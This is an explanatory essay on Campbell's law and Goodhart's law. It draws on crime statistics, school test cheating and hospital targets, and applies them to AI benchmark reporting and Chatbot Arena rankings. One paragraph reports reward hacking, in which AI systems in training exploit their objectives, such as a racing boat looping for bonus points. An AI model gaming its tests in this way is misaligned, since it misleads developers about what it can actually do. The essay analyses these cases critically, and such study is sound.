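# How evaluation scores change the behaviour of the people who build and test AI

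## What Campbell's law claims about numbers used for decisions

Campbell's law is the claim that when people use a number to make decisions, there is pressure to distort it, the number loses its meaning, and the work it measures suffers too. The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated it in 1976 in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper on how governments can find out whether their social programmes work.

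Companies that build AI models depend on such numbers. When Meta released its language model Llama 4 in April 2025, it published scores on several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

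Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* notes that Meta executive Ahmad Al-Dahle had instead blamed differences between cloud services for the gaps that appeared when others tried to reproduce the results. LeCun also says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he speaks as a senior colleague who did not run the tests.

### The two halves of the law

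"The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator will be "the more apt" to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. These claims are now known as one law, but Campbell called them "these two laws", and it helps to keep them separate. Indicator corruption means that the number stops tracking what it used to track. Process distortion means that the activity itself gets worse as people try to improve the number. Campbell thought both happen when a school teaches toward a test, with the scores becoming a poorer measure of what pupils know and the teaching getting worse.

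The corruption of a number and the distortion of the work it measures can each occur alone. If a company picks a different version of its model for each benchmark, the table of scores misleads readers, but the models themselves are no worse. If engineers spend a year on the sort of puzzle a benchmark contains and neglect what their users ask for, the score may be perfectly accurate about puzzles, but the year's work has still been misdirected. The engineers need not be dishonest. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes how managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for their goal and start to treat it as the goal, a habit that management researchers call strategy surrogation.

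Campbell worded his claim with some care. "The more" makes it a matter of degree, so a number nobody uses should stay fairly accurate, and numbers used to decide jobs and money should be most at risk. He wrote of corruption *pressures*, which people may resist. He offered the laws "at least for the U.S. scene", though he went on to cite Soviet factories. He also called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and allowed that some official figures, such as the American cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune. Others have since made broader claims, including researchers who spoke to the University of Bonn (2023). They concluded that a fundamental principle of information or control applies wherever people are guided by a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what they want.

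### Goodhart's law

Many people who discuss AI scores cite a different law, Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975. Britain had changed how it managed money and credit in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks elsewhere had similar trouble. To control inflation, each had targeted the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway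 line" and based it on only limited observation.

Goodhart's sentence is about a statistical relation, which can fail even when nobody acts in bad faith. A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University imagines a government that hopes to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. The plan fails without anyone cheating, because couples marry without rings and people have children without marrying. Campbell, by contrast, writes about people with something to gain. Manheim makes the same distinction, saying that Campbell describes participants who exploit a metric, while Goodhart describes a metric that no longer supports the same inferences after the rules change.

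Campbell's law and Goodhart's law overlap, and common usage has blurred them further. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than from Goodhart. She wrote it in a 1997 paper on audits in British universities, which FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* cites. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) found that people use the name for several distinct failures, and wondered whether the term had become ambiguous. Goodhart later considered motives too, observing that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation of the outcome when they notice it. This is very close to Campbell's law, and it extends the suspicion to the people doing the measuring.

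Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, connect the statistical and human sides in a small mathematical model. A statistician publishes a formula that uses people's characteristics to predict something about them, such as whether they will repay a loan. People want a high prediction, and each can inflate a characteristic by some amount *a*. This raises the prediction by *b* × *a*, where *b* is the weight of that characteristic in the formula. In the simplest version, it takes *c* × *a*²/2 units of effort, where *c* sets how hard it is to inflate the characteristic, so large lies take disproportionately more effort. The best choice is *a* = *b*/*c*, which makes the prediction too high by *b*²/*c*. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 4, everybody inflates the characteristic by half a unit, uses half a unit of effort and raises their prediction by a full unit.

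Inflation in this version does not depend on a person's true characteristics, so everyone's prediction is too high by the same amount. Their ranking stays correct, and the statistician can correct the formula by subtracting a constant. But people still waste effort on manipulation that no longer gains them anything, because anyone who stopped would fall behind. Correcting the indicator can therefore leave the process distorted. The correction also assumes that manipulation is equally easy for everyone. If a large laboratory can inflate a score more easily than a small one, the ranking will be wrong too.

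### Who makes AI scores and who uses them

Many people help produce a benchmark score, though it looks impersonal. The developer, meaning the company, laboratory or research group that builds a model, often runs the test and chooses the test setup (the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget). Other scores depend on human opinion. A rater, or annotator, is a person who labels data or judges a model's answers, sometimes for pay. A red-teamer is a person who tries to make a model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving dangerous instructions, so that the developer can find and fix the weakness. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by benchmark score or, as on the website Chatbot Arena, by the votes of visitors who compare answers.

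People use these numbers to make decisions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) says that laboratories advertise new models with their coding scores and that businesses consult those scores when choosing which tools to buy. Journalists and investors read the scores published at launch. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmark results among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Managers also use scores to judge their staff. LeCun told the Financial Times that after the Llama 4 affair Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the company's whole generative AI organisation.

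Research money has followed scores for decades. In 1987, the first speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the American military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI could not beat plain statistical methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that this result helped bring on a long slump in interest and funding, and that a strong result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, helped end it in 2012. By Campbell's reasoning, scores that influence funding this much are especially prone to distortion.

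### Three responses to a number that matters

People who need a better number can improve what it measures, improve only the number without breaking any rules, or falsify it. Manheim's classroom example can be extended to cover all three. A teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each pupil asks. One pupil reads ahead and asks about whatever is puzzling, as the teacher hoped. Another gets the marks within the rules by asking whatever comes to mind, which wastes everyone's time. A third persuades the classmate who keeps the tally to record a few questions that were never asked.

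For a developer, improvement means building a model that writes better software, so that its score rises as a result. Working on the number might mean tuning the model to the format of one test, or choosing a test setup that favours it. Falsification means reporting something untrue, such as a score that the named model did not achieve.

The middle response causes most of the disagreement, because the people who do it can usually say that they followed the rules. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, frontline staff with targets do not necessarily fake anything, but they find out how to "massage the figures". This can be hard to distinguish from falsification. The University of Bonn retells a case from colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid citizens for every rat tail they handed in. Some catchers evidently cut off the tails and let the rats go, presumably to breed, and a few people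 set up rat farms. The tails were real and qualified for the bounty, but a tail was supposed to show that somebody had removed a rat from the city's sewers, and tails from farms did not show that.

A number can reasonably be called falsified when someone who relies on it would come to believe something false about how it was produced. By that test, presenting scores from several versions of Llama 4 as the record of a single model would be falsification, while using several versions and saying so plainly would only be working to raise the number.

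Models can also exploit tests, which is a separate problem. In reward hacking, a model in training finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. TDWI (2026) recounts two well-known cases: a robot that was supposed to move fast made itself very tall and fell over, and a simulated racing boat drove in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the course. Nobody intended to mislead anyone in either case. Training may well reduce the problem, and the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). But better-behaved models would not stop a developer from selecting which results to publish. The two problems occur together when a model gets a suspiciously good score by exploiting a flaw and the people who benefit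 from the score do not look into it.

### What would count as evidence

The sign of indicator corruption is a score that rises while an independent measure of the same ability stays flat. A rising score alone is not enough evidence, since models do improve. The second measure must also be one that nobody had a reason to distort. Such comparisons are hard to make when developers say little about how they got their figures. In September 2026, published coding results made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better than OpenAI's GPT-6 and far better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted that conclusion because laboratories often publish such results with very little detail about the test setup. Ganhotra would require every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the tasks.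 The second score could partly check the first.

The two measures can disagree even when nobody has tried to influence the score. Manheim points out that height correlates with basketball skill, but that among the tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the very tallest. Similarly, the model at the top of a leaderboard will often not be the best by another measure. A gap between the measures is much better evidence of Campbell's mechanism if it widens as the stakes rise, or if it appears mainly for developers who had the opportunity to influence the score.

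Process distortion requires a different kind of proof. Someone has to show that people shifted their work from the goal to the number, for example with records of how they spent their time or a comparison of what they did before and after the number began to matter. Insider testimony helps, but it is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, for the reason Campbell gave about his own anecdotes.

Evidence could also count against the law. If important decisions depend on a score for years and independent measures keep rising along with it, the pressure has done less harm than Campbell feared. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes a middle view, considering benchmarks fundamentally broken but accepting that they have driven progress. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in an interview with Quanta Magazine.

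## Campbell's social-program cases and the later tests of his law

Campbell illustrated his law with six cases from American and Soviet public life. He took this "predominantly anecdotal" evidence seriously, and drew most of it from other scholars' writing. Later researchers had police records, pupils' answer sheets and hospital data, so they could test the law more strictly than he did.

### The six cases

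| Number | What depended on it | What people did to the number | What happened to the activity | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Chicago elections | Jobs, money and power | Tried continually to corrupt the count | Campbell does not describe it | Public reputation, set against that of the census |
| Police clearance rate (the share of recorded crimes that police solve) | Pressure from officials and the public | Left complaints off the books; collected doubtful confessions | Burglars who confessed to more crimes got lighter sentences | Illustrations from Jerome Skolnick's 1966 book on policing |
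| Cases handled, or people placed in jobs, by an employment office | Staff ratings | Rushed interviews; concentrated on the easiest applicants | People who most needed help got less of it | Examples from Peter Blau's book on bureaucracy and a related article |
| Pupils' test gains in Texarkana | Contractors' pay | Taught the answers to questions on the final test | Teaching served one test | An outside evaluator's discovery, which Robert Stake described in 1971 |
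| Soviet factory output by value, weight or number of items | Official judgement of the factory | Made whatever raised the total | Too many unneeded goods and too few needed ones | Two American reviews of a large Soviet literature |
| Count of enemy dead in Vietnam | Ratings of battalions and other units | Sought bodies to count, with loose ideas of who was an enemy | Units pursued bodies as well as territory, or instead of it | Campbell's own account, with no study cited |

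Campbell compares only one of his cases, Chicago's elections, with a number under less pressure to be distorted, the census. People trusted the census but not the vote, even though officials took elaborate precautions to protect the vote and did little to protect the census. Campbell thought the public was right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently ignored the census. For decades they had neglected to redraw electoral districts after each count, although the Constitution required it. Campbell measured neither fraud in the vote nor errors in the census, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. He had also pointed out in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that a state could lose seats in Congress because of a census, so some people had a reason to distort it.

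Police can raise a clearance rate by solving more crimes or by recording fewer. Nobody kept an independent list of complaints, so missing ones were hard to find. Skolnick also described how burglars caught in the act could bargain for lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The more they confessed to, the better the bargain. He believed that many of these confessions were false. If so, the police were rewarding suspects for lying and closing cases while the real burglars stayed free.

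Soviet nail factories made their largest nails when officials judged them by weight, and their smallest when officials judged them by the number of nails. The reported totals could be accurate in both cases. Campbell notes that value, weight and item counts had all been useful summaries of a factory's productivity before officials turned them into goals. They stopped being useful because managers changed what the factories made.

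In Texarkana, private contractors brought teaching machines and individual lessons to children who had fallen behind. The schools agreed to pay them according to each pupil's gain on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions that were going to be on it. They argued that the contract defined the goal as higher scores on that one test. Most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but educators were still arguing over whether contractors could fairly drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. Campbell also reports rumours that staff in other programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, or taught only the lowest scorers. Selecting the lowest scorers produces a gain even if the teaching has no effect, because a very low score usually includes some bad luck, and the pupils' luck will on average be better on the next test.

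The American military adopted the body count as a reform. Earlier estimates of enemy casualties in Vietnam had been impossible to check and implausibly large, so the military switched to counting only the bodies left on the battlefield, even if this meant undercounting. It then began to judge units by the count. Campbell blamed this for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he offered no evidence about Calley's motives. The earlier part of the story is more useful because, by Campbell's account, even a cautious, checkable definition did not keep the count reliable once officers' reputations depended on it.

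### Thefts worth $49

Campbell mentions in passing that the "main effect" of President Richard Nixon's campaign against crime was to corrupt the crime figures. He cites, among other works, a conference paper on Washington, D.C. The published version, *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974), is much better evidence than any of his six cases, and it makes a smaller claim than Campbell does.

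Nixon had promised in the 1968 campaign to make Washington a "national laboratory" for fighting crime, because the federal government controlled the city. The police force grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 by September 1970. The city also expanded drug treatment and installed brighter street lights. People judged the results by the FBI's Crime Index, which added together seven kinds of crime, including thefts of property worth $50 or more. Washington's total rose from 49,360 in 1968 to 62,229 in 1969, then fell to 59,311 in 1970.

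The $50 line gave the police a lot of discretion because officers had to put a value on property that was no longer there. A theft valued at $49 did not count in the Index. Jerry Wilson became chief of police in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime in their districts. Two years later Patrick Collins, a reporter for the *Washington Daily News*, found thefts that police had valued at roughly $49 although insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more. The police replied that stolen property is hard to value and that there had always been mistakes.

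Seidman and Couzens realised that the dispute depended on whether the mistakes had changed. Thieves' habits change little from month to month, and inflation should slowly push more thefts over $50. The share of thefts above $50 had been rising in large American cities. It rose in Washington too until 1969, then dropped sharply in 1970.

They checked this with monthly figures from July 1967 to June 1971, fitting a straight line that predicts the number of small thefts from the number of large ones:

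small thefts = *A* + *B* × large thefts

Up to August 1969, *A* was about 422 and *B* was 1.242, so each additional large theft in a month went with about one and a quarter additional small ones. After August 1969, *A* was about 1,584 and *B* was 0.306, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For a month with 800 large thefts, the earlier line predicts about 1,415 small thefts and the later line about 1,828. One would expect this change if officers had begun moving thefts from one side of $50 to the other.

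A Chow test checks whether such a change could be due to chance. It compares how well one line fits the whole period with how well two separate lines fit the two parts. If the relationship had stayed the same, splitting the data would hardly improve the fit. The test statistic, *F*, would then usually be near 1, but Seidman and Couzens got 86.35.

That figure exaggerates their certainty. The test assumes that an unusually high number of small thefts in one month doesn't make a high number in the next month any more likely. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which checks this assumption, should be close to 2, but it was 1.18 for the first period, 0.74 for the second and 0.21 for the whole. Neighbouring months were evidently alike, so the 48 months held less independent information than the test assumes. Seidman and Couzens called these values unacceptable and put more weight on the graphs. The two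 kinds of theft had moved roughly in parallel since January 1962, but diverged for at least a year after Wilson took over. It is hard to believe that they diverged because the larger police force deterred big thefts more than small ones, since often nobody knows the size of a theft until the police have valued it.

The police offered a better explanation. They said officers had often recorded petty thefts, especially those of $5 or less, in a non-criminal "complaint book" along with dog bites and other minor matters. Wilson ordered an end to the books in November 1969, so many small thefts would have entered the statistics for the first time. Seidman and Couzens responded by removing every theft under $5 from the figures. The remaining series had a correlation of 0.989 with the original and diverged from the large thefts in almost the same way, though perhaps a little later. This is a good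 answer if the complaint books held mostly thefts under $5, but it would not reveal whether officers had also been recording $20 thefts in them.

An outside audit gave the suspicion some support. The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst sampled 440 thefts that police had valued at between $35 and $65 during the three years to June 1972. Its auditors found 74 errors, of which 64 made the crime look less serious and nine made it look more serious. Honest mistakes should have been more evenly divided. But the period they audited began only a month before Wilson's appointment, so the auditors could not say whether undervaluing had become more common under him.

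Some of the fall in crime was probably real. Large thefts fell by 2,094 between 1969 and 1970, which is 72% of the net fall in the whole Index, but the later fall was broader. Washington recorded 4,281 car thefts in the first half of 1971, down from 5,448 in the same months of 1970. A car theft counted whatever the car was worth, so undervaluing the cars can't explain that drop. Seidman and Couzens concluded that downgrading explained "at least part of the decline", which fits these figures better than Campbell's "main effect" does. They had no evidence that policing got worse, or that Wilson told anyone to change a report. Wilson denied that the department had manipulated its figures, though he said he would probably have lost his job if crime had not fallen.

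Seidman and Couzens looked less closely at 29 other cities and found nothing similar in most of them, though the pattern did appear for some months in Baltimore, Atlanta, Chicago, Cleveland, Oakland and Seattle. Baltimore patrolmen had told a newspaper that they were under orders to downgrade certain reports, which police officials denied. The method can only detect a change in habits, so it would miss a city that had always faked its figures, as Philadelphia may have. Reformers there discovered in the early 1950s that a single district had handled 5,000 more complaints than it recorded.

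### Test scores in schools

Researchers can check school test scores by giving pupils a second test of the same subject, which was not possible with the Washington records. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) did this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, one of the first studies of its kind. They collected results from several districts over four years and gave pupils similar but unfamiliar tests. Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) reports that the first results came from third-graders in a large urban district, and that the researchers found wide gaps between the two sets of scores, which meant the pupils knew much less than their usual scores suggested.

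In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's own test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples pupils across the country. Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the national test showed the state gains to be "bogus". Some difference is natural, since two reading tests never cover exactly the same skills, but it is hard to see how pupils could have become much better readers in two years without any sign of it on the national test, for which schools had little reason to prepare them.

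Neither comparison shows what the schools had done. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for outright cheating by teachers and administrators, such as changing pupils' answers after a test. They had Chicago pupils' answers to every test question in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes, and searched for classes with two warning signs.

One sign of cheating was a big gain that did not last, as you would expect if the pupils had learned nothing. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), then added the square of this year's rank to the square of one minus next year's rank. A class that ranked 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 0.95² + 0.90², or 1.71. A class in the middle both times gets 0.50. The other sign was an odd pattern of answers, such as most of a weak class giving the same correct answers to the last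 and hardest questions.

Either sign can appear by chance. The two were almost uncorrelated among the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, but the correlation rose sharply among the most suspicious classes. Jacob and Levitt used the ordinary classes to estimate how many would show both signs without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year. When they altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who corrected six answers for half the class, their method detected fewer than 60% of cases.

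The school system then let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002, a few weeks after the regular test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The results showed that the method could distinguish good teachers from dishonest ones. The average Chicago class had gained 14.3 points in reading over the year. Classes suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points, but their gain fell to 12.6 on the retest. Classes with large gains and normal answers had gained 20.6 points, and their gain on the retest was 21.1.

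Cheating also increased with pressure. From 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it later stopped promoting pupils who missed minimum scores. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the probability of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Stronger classrooms were at little risk from either policy and showed no significant change. This comparison isolates Campbell's proposed mechanism better than any of his own cases do, because teachers across the city gave the same test but only some were at risk from the results.

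Some researchers think this argument gives too much weight to high stakes. Richard Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, calls the evidence that stakes inflate scores "less than abundant". He objects that supporters of the claim rely on their own study, which did not identify the district or the tests. A critic of Koretz in the Nonpartisan Education Review argues that lax test security causes the worst inflation, and that decades of experiments on coaching have found only modest effects.

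Phelps is right that outsiders cannot recheck results from an anonymous district, though the Kentucky results are not anonymous. The Chicago findings support both sides of the argument about security, because loose security gave teachers the opportunity to cheat and the new penalties gave some of them a motive. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, and the false gains disappeared in the controlled retest. But cheating rose after 1996 only where the new penalties were a threat. How far ordinary, honest test preparation inflates scores is a separate question, and the critics may well be right that the effect is often small.

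Cheating makes test scores less accurate, but Campbell also predicted that teaching would suffer. Jacob and Levitt cite studies in which schools neglected untested subjects, moved more pupils into special education, suspended disruptive pupils during the tests and served more calories on test days. Rothstein (2008), in *Holding Accountability to Account*, quotes Chester Finn and Diane Ravitch admitting that they had not foreseen how standards-based reform would become a "basic-skills frenzy". But Jacob and Levitt also cite several studies suggesting that holding schools to account can raise achievement. The same policy can lead pupils to learn more arithmetic and less history, and a mathematics test will measure only the change in arithmetic.

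### Waiting times in hospitals

English hospitals provide the best evidence against a strong version of the law. In the early 2000s the government set a target that no emergency patient should wait more than four hours for treatment. Hospitals initially had to meet it for 98% of patients, and some managers lost their jobs over poor results. By Campbell's reasoning, this pressure should have quickly corrupted the figure.

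Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, the public bodies that run the hospitals. They looked for effort substitution, where staff neglect work that nobody measures, and for gaming, where staff make the measured work look better than it is. Waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the predicted harmful effects.

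This is a serious result because it covers every trust and tests predictions that critics had made in advance. But it rules out only the distortions that Kelman and Friedman could look for, and other researchers have found distortions. The economist Graham Cookson concluded that English waiting-time targets reduced waits but worsened other aspects of quality, such as readmissions, according to the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation. His finding and Kelman and Friedman's can both be true if different targets had different effects. In New Zealand, where the emergency target was six hours, staff in at least four health districts discharged patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or recorded waits as over for patients who had neither left nor been admitted.

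Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood took a gloomier view of English health targets in 2006. The University of Oxford's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management*, which the university wrote to show the influence of work by Hood and others, compares the distortions with those in planned economies like the Soviet one. For example, if an ambulance service has to reach the most urgent calls within eight minutes, its managers have less reason to get faster once it meets the target. Hood calls this a threshold effect. If they expect a good year to bring a tougher target, they may hold back, which is a ratchet effect. If crews concentrate on the clock and neglect the quality of care, that is output distortion.

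These descriptions of incentives do not establish how often managers give in to them. Hood also distinguishes between using the same number as a target, in a league table, and as background information for managers, and he argues that the ill effects of one use need not follow from the others. A hospital might therefore keep honest records of waiting times for years and start to distort them only after the government attached a penalty to the figures.

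### When pressure does damage

An indicator can stay reliable even when much depends on it. Campbell treated the American cost-of-living index as an exception to his law, although it already influenced political decisions when he wrote and, like the unemployment figures, had embarrassed the governments that published it. The index probably stayed reliable because the government's statisticians were not held responsible for rising prices. In Washington, by contrast, police officers recorded the crimes on which their commanders' jobs depended. A developer that runs its own benchmark tests and decides what to publish is closer to the position of the police.

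Some things are also harder to misreport than others. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police and reformed their record-keeping, reported thefts under $50 rose from about 10,000 a year to about 30,000, but recorded murders hardly changed, as Campbell showed in *Reforms as Experiments*. A killing is harder for police to overlook than a petty theft. The Vietnam body count was easier to corrupt than Chicago's murder figures because someone had to decide whether each dead person had been an enemy.

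A sharp cut-off makes the problem worse because a small adjustment can bring a large reward. An officer who took two dollars off the value of a stolen radio could remove a serious crime from the Index. Teachers in Chicago cheated most for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, who had a realistic chance of crossing the probation policy's cut-off. Rothstein describes a similar response that involves no cheating, in which schools concentrate on "bubble" pupils just below the pass mark and neglect those far above or below it.

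How much of the job the number measures also matters. Rothstein imagines paying diplomats according to how many dinners they attend. Dinners may help diplomacy, but diplomats would soon attend far more of them, and the national interest would suffer. Patients, however, care directly about waiting times, so a hospital that shortens its waits has done some good even if it does nothing else.

People are probably most tempted to distort a measure when they cannot reach the goal honestly. Campbell observed that governments tend to give new programmes the problems that ordinary institutions have failed to solve, with too little money and exaggerated promises of success. The weakest Chicago schools were in this position because they had to meet a reading standard and had no quick way to do so. English hospitals, by contrast, evidently could shorten their waits, which may be why Kelman and Friedman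 found so little distortion, though their result does not prove it.

### Campbell's safeguards

Campbell wanted researchers to study how people had uncovered corruption and to build whatever had helped them into future programmes. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors. In a later experiment with paid contractors, the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog, and it had good reason to scrutinise the results of outsiders doing its members' work. In 1969 Campbell had proposed that the political opposition should be free to add its own measures of a programme's success, with the basic records open to the public and audited by both parties, as votes are. But by his own account, Chicago's elaborate precautions had not made its vote counts trustworthy.

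Outsiders also need records from before the pressure began. The Washington auditors did not have them, and the police department whose figures they were checking had signed their contract. Even accurate figures can mislead without a longer history. Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record number of road deaths in 1955, and the governor credited the policy with the fall from 324 deaths to 284 the following year. Campbell pointed out that deaths had often swung by similar amounts, and that a record year is usually followed by a lower one whatever anyone does. He therefore advised administrators who only needed a good result to start their programs in the worst year and the worst place. After comparing Connecticut with neighbouring states over several years, he still concluded that the crackdown had helped somewhat.

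Campbell also recommended using several measures, each with different flaws. The management scholar V. F. Ridgway had doubted in 1956 that this would help, and the Washington police figures suggest why. Suppose a department records 1,000 serious crimes and solves 200, a clearance rate of 20%. If it reclassifies 100 of the unsolved crimes as minor, serious crime falls by 10% and the clearance rate rises to about 22%. Each false entry improves both measures, as Seidman and Couzens noted. Using several measures works better if different people collect them, because then nobody can improve them all with the same trick. A survey asking residents whether they had been victims of crime would have been harder for the police to influence.

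Campbell also proposed studying numbers that had resisted corruption, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, to find out what protected them. One possible safeguard appeared in Chicago's schools, where teachers were much less likely to cheat if their classrooms had pupils from two grades, probably because they would have had to falsify two different tests. Jacob and Levitt thought that security of the kind used for American college entrance tests could greatly reduce this sort of cheating at fairly low cost. Such security would not stop schools from neglecting untested subjects.

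Campbell's most demanding proposal was that researchers should compare only policies that any competent administrator could adopt, and refuse to evaluate particular administrators, pupils or welfare recipients. He thought this was morally right, but admitted that he also recommended it out of "cowardice", because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the measurements. Under his rule, Washington's crime figures could have been used to learn whether street lights prevent theft, but not to decide whether to keep Chief Wilson.

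Few governments would accept this, since they often collect such numbers to find out who is doing a bad job. Rothstein documents the damage at length but accepts that rewarding people for results may sometimes do more good than harm. The Health Foundation's *On targets* suggests a compromise for English hospitals, which is to keep the targets but review them regularly, rely less on penalties, and give the hospitals more help in meeting them.

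## How developers tune and select models for a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous AI models a question, read both answers and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

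Most of Arena's voters gain nothing from the result and do not know whose model they are judging, although researchers have found ways to identify the models and rig the vote. A developer can also influence the ranking without rigging votes, by tuning a model to voters' tastes or by testing many versions and releasing only the one that voters like best.

### From votes to a rating

Arena calls each comparison a battle. It can't rank models fairly by their share of wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rate players in sports and games. The method gives each model *i* a strength *β*ᵢ and assumes that

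chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ))

Arena calculates the model strengths under which the actual votes are most probable. It then converts these strengths to a more readable scale, on which a model *D* points ahead should win with odds of 10^(*D*/400) to one.

Suppose model A beats model B in 640 of 1,000 battles. The odds are 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to one, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points. If B beats model C equally often, C is another 100 points behind. A should then beat C with odds of 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.2 to one, and win 76% of the time. Arena can calculate this even if nobody has compared A with C.

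A rating based on few votes is partly luck. Against evenly matched opponents, its standard error (the typical size of the error) is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and a little over 6 after 3,000. Arena publishes an interval around each score, and in setting a model's official rank it counts only the models that are clearly better given these intervals.

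The Bradley–Terry model requires that a chain of comparisons link every AI model to every other and that the questions stay similar. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at tennis, we learn little about how Tom would do against Ronald at chess. The votes for each model must also be a fair sample of the votes it would get in the long run. Arena can meet this condition even if it shows some models more often than others, since the extra votes just make those models' ratings more precise. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which introduced the system, proposed choosing the pairs deliberately for efficiency. But the sample stops being fair when somebody decides which results to keep after seeing them.

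### Private tests before a launch

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. Visitors enjoy trying new models early, and developers get feedback before deciding what to launch. When a developer tests *N* versions and publishes only the highest scorer, which is called best-of-*N* selection, the public never sees the other scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing on Arena had distorted its ranking in favour of a few large companies. They studied about 2 million battles involving 243 models. Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so they also collected 5,864 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, asking each model who it was. They counted 27 codenamed models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from university laboratories. Meta had 16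 more on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

The count of 27 Meta codenames relies on the models' replies about who made them, which are unreliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems gave replies identifying them as ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 codenames were linked to Meta by four replies or fewer, but the other 20 each named Meta or its Llama models at least eight times. Arena did not dispute the count in its response. The count covers only one quarter, in which Meta was preparing a major launch, so it may exaggerate how unusual Meta was.

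Many of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study after one of those models seemed to be getting too few battles. They disclosed this interest in the paper. Cohere could submit its own models, so they could also run experiments that most outsiders couldn't.

LMArena denied giving anyone special treatment. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that any developer could submit as many public and private versions as LMArena had capacity to test, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also rejected the charge that it had an "unstated policy", pointing to its March 2024 rules on unreleased models.

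Under those rules, which LMSYS (2024) published when it ran the site, the leaderboard will list only models that other people can use. But Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear. The nine Cohere tests are weak evidence that everybody knew this was allowed, since Cohere says it had never submitted a private variant before its researchers began investigating the practice.

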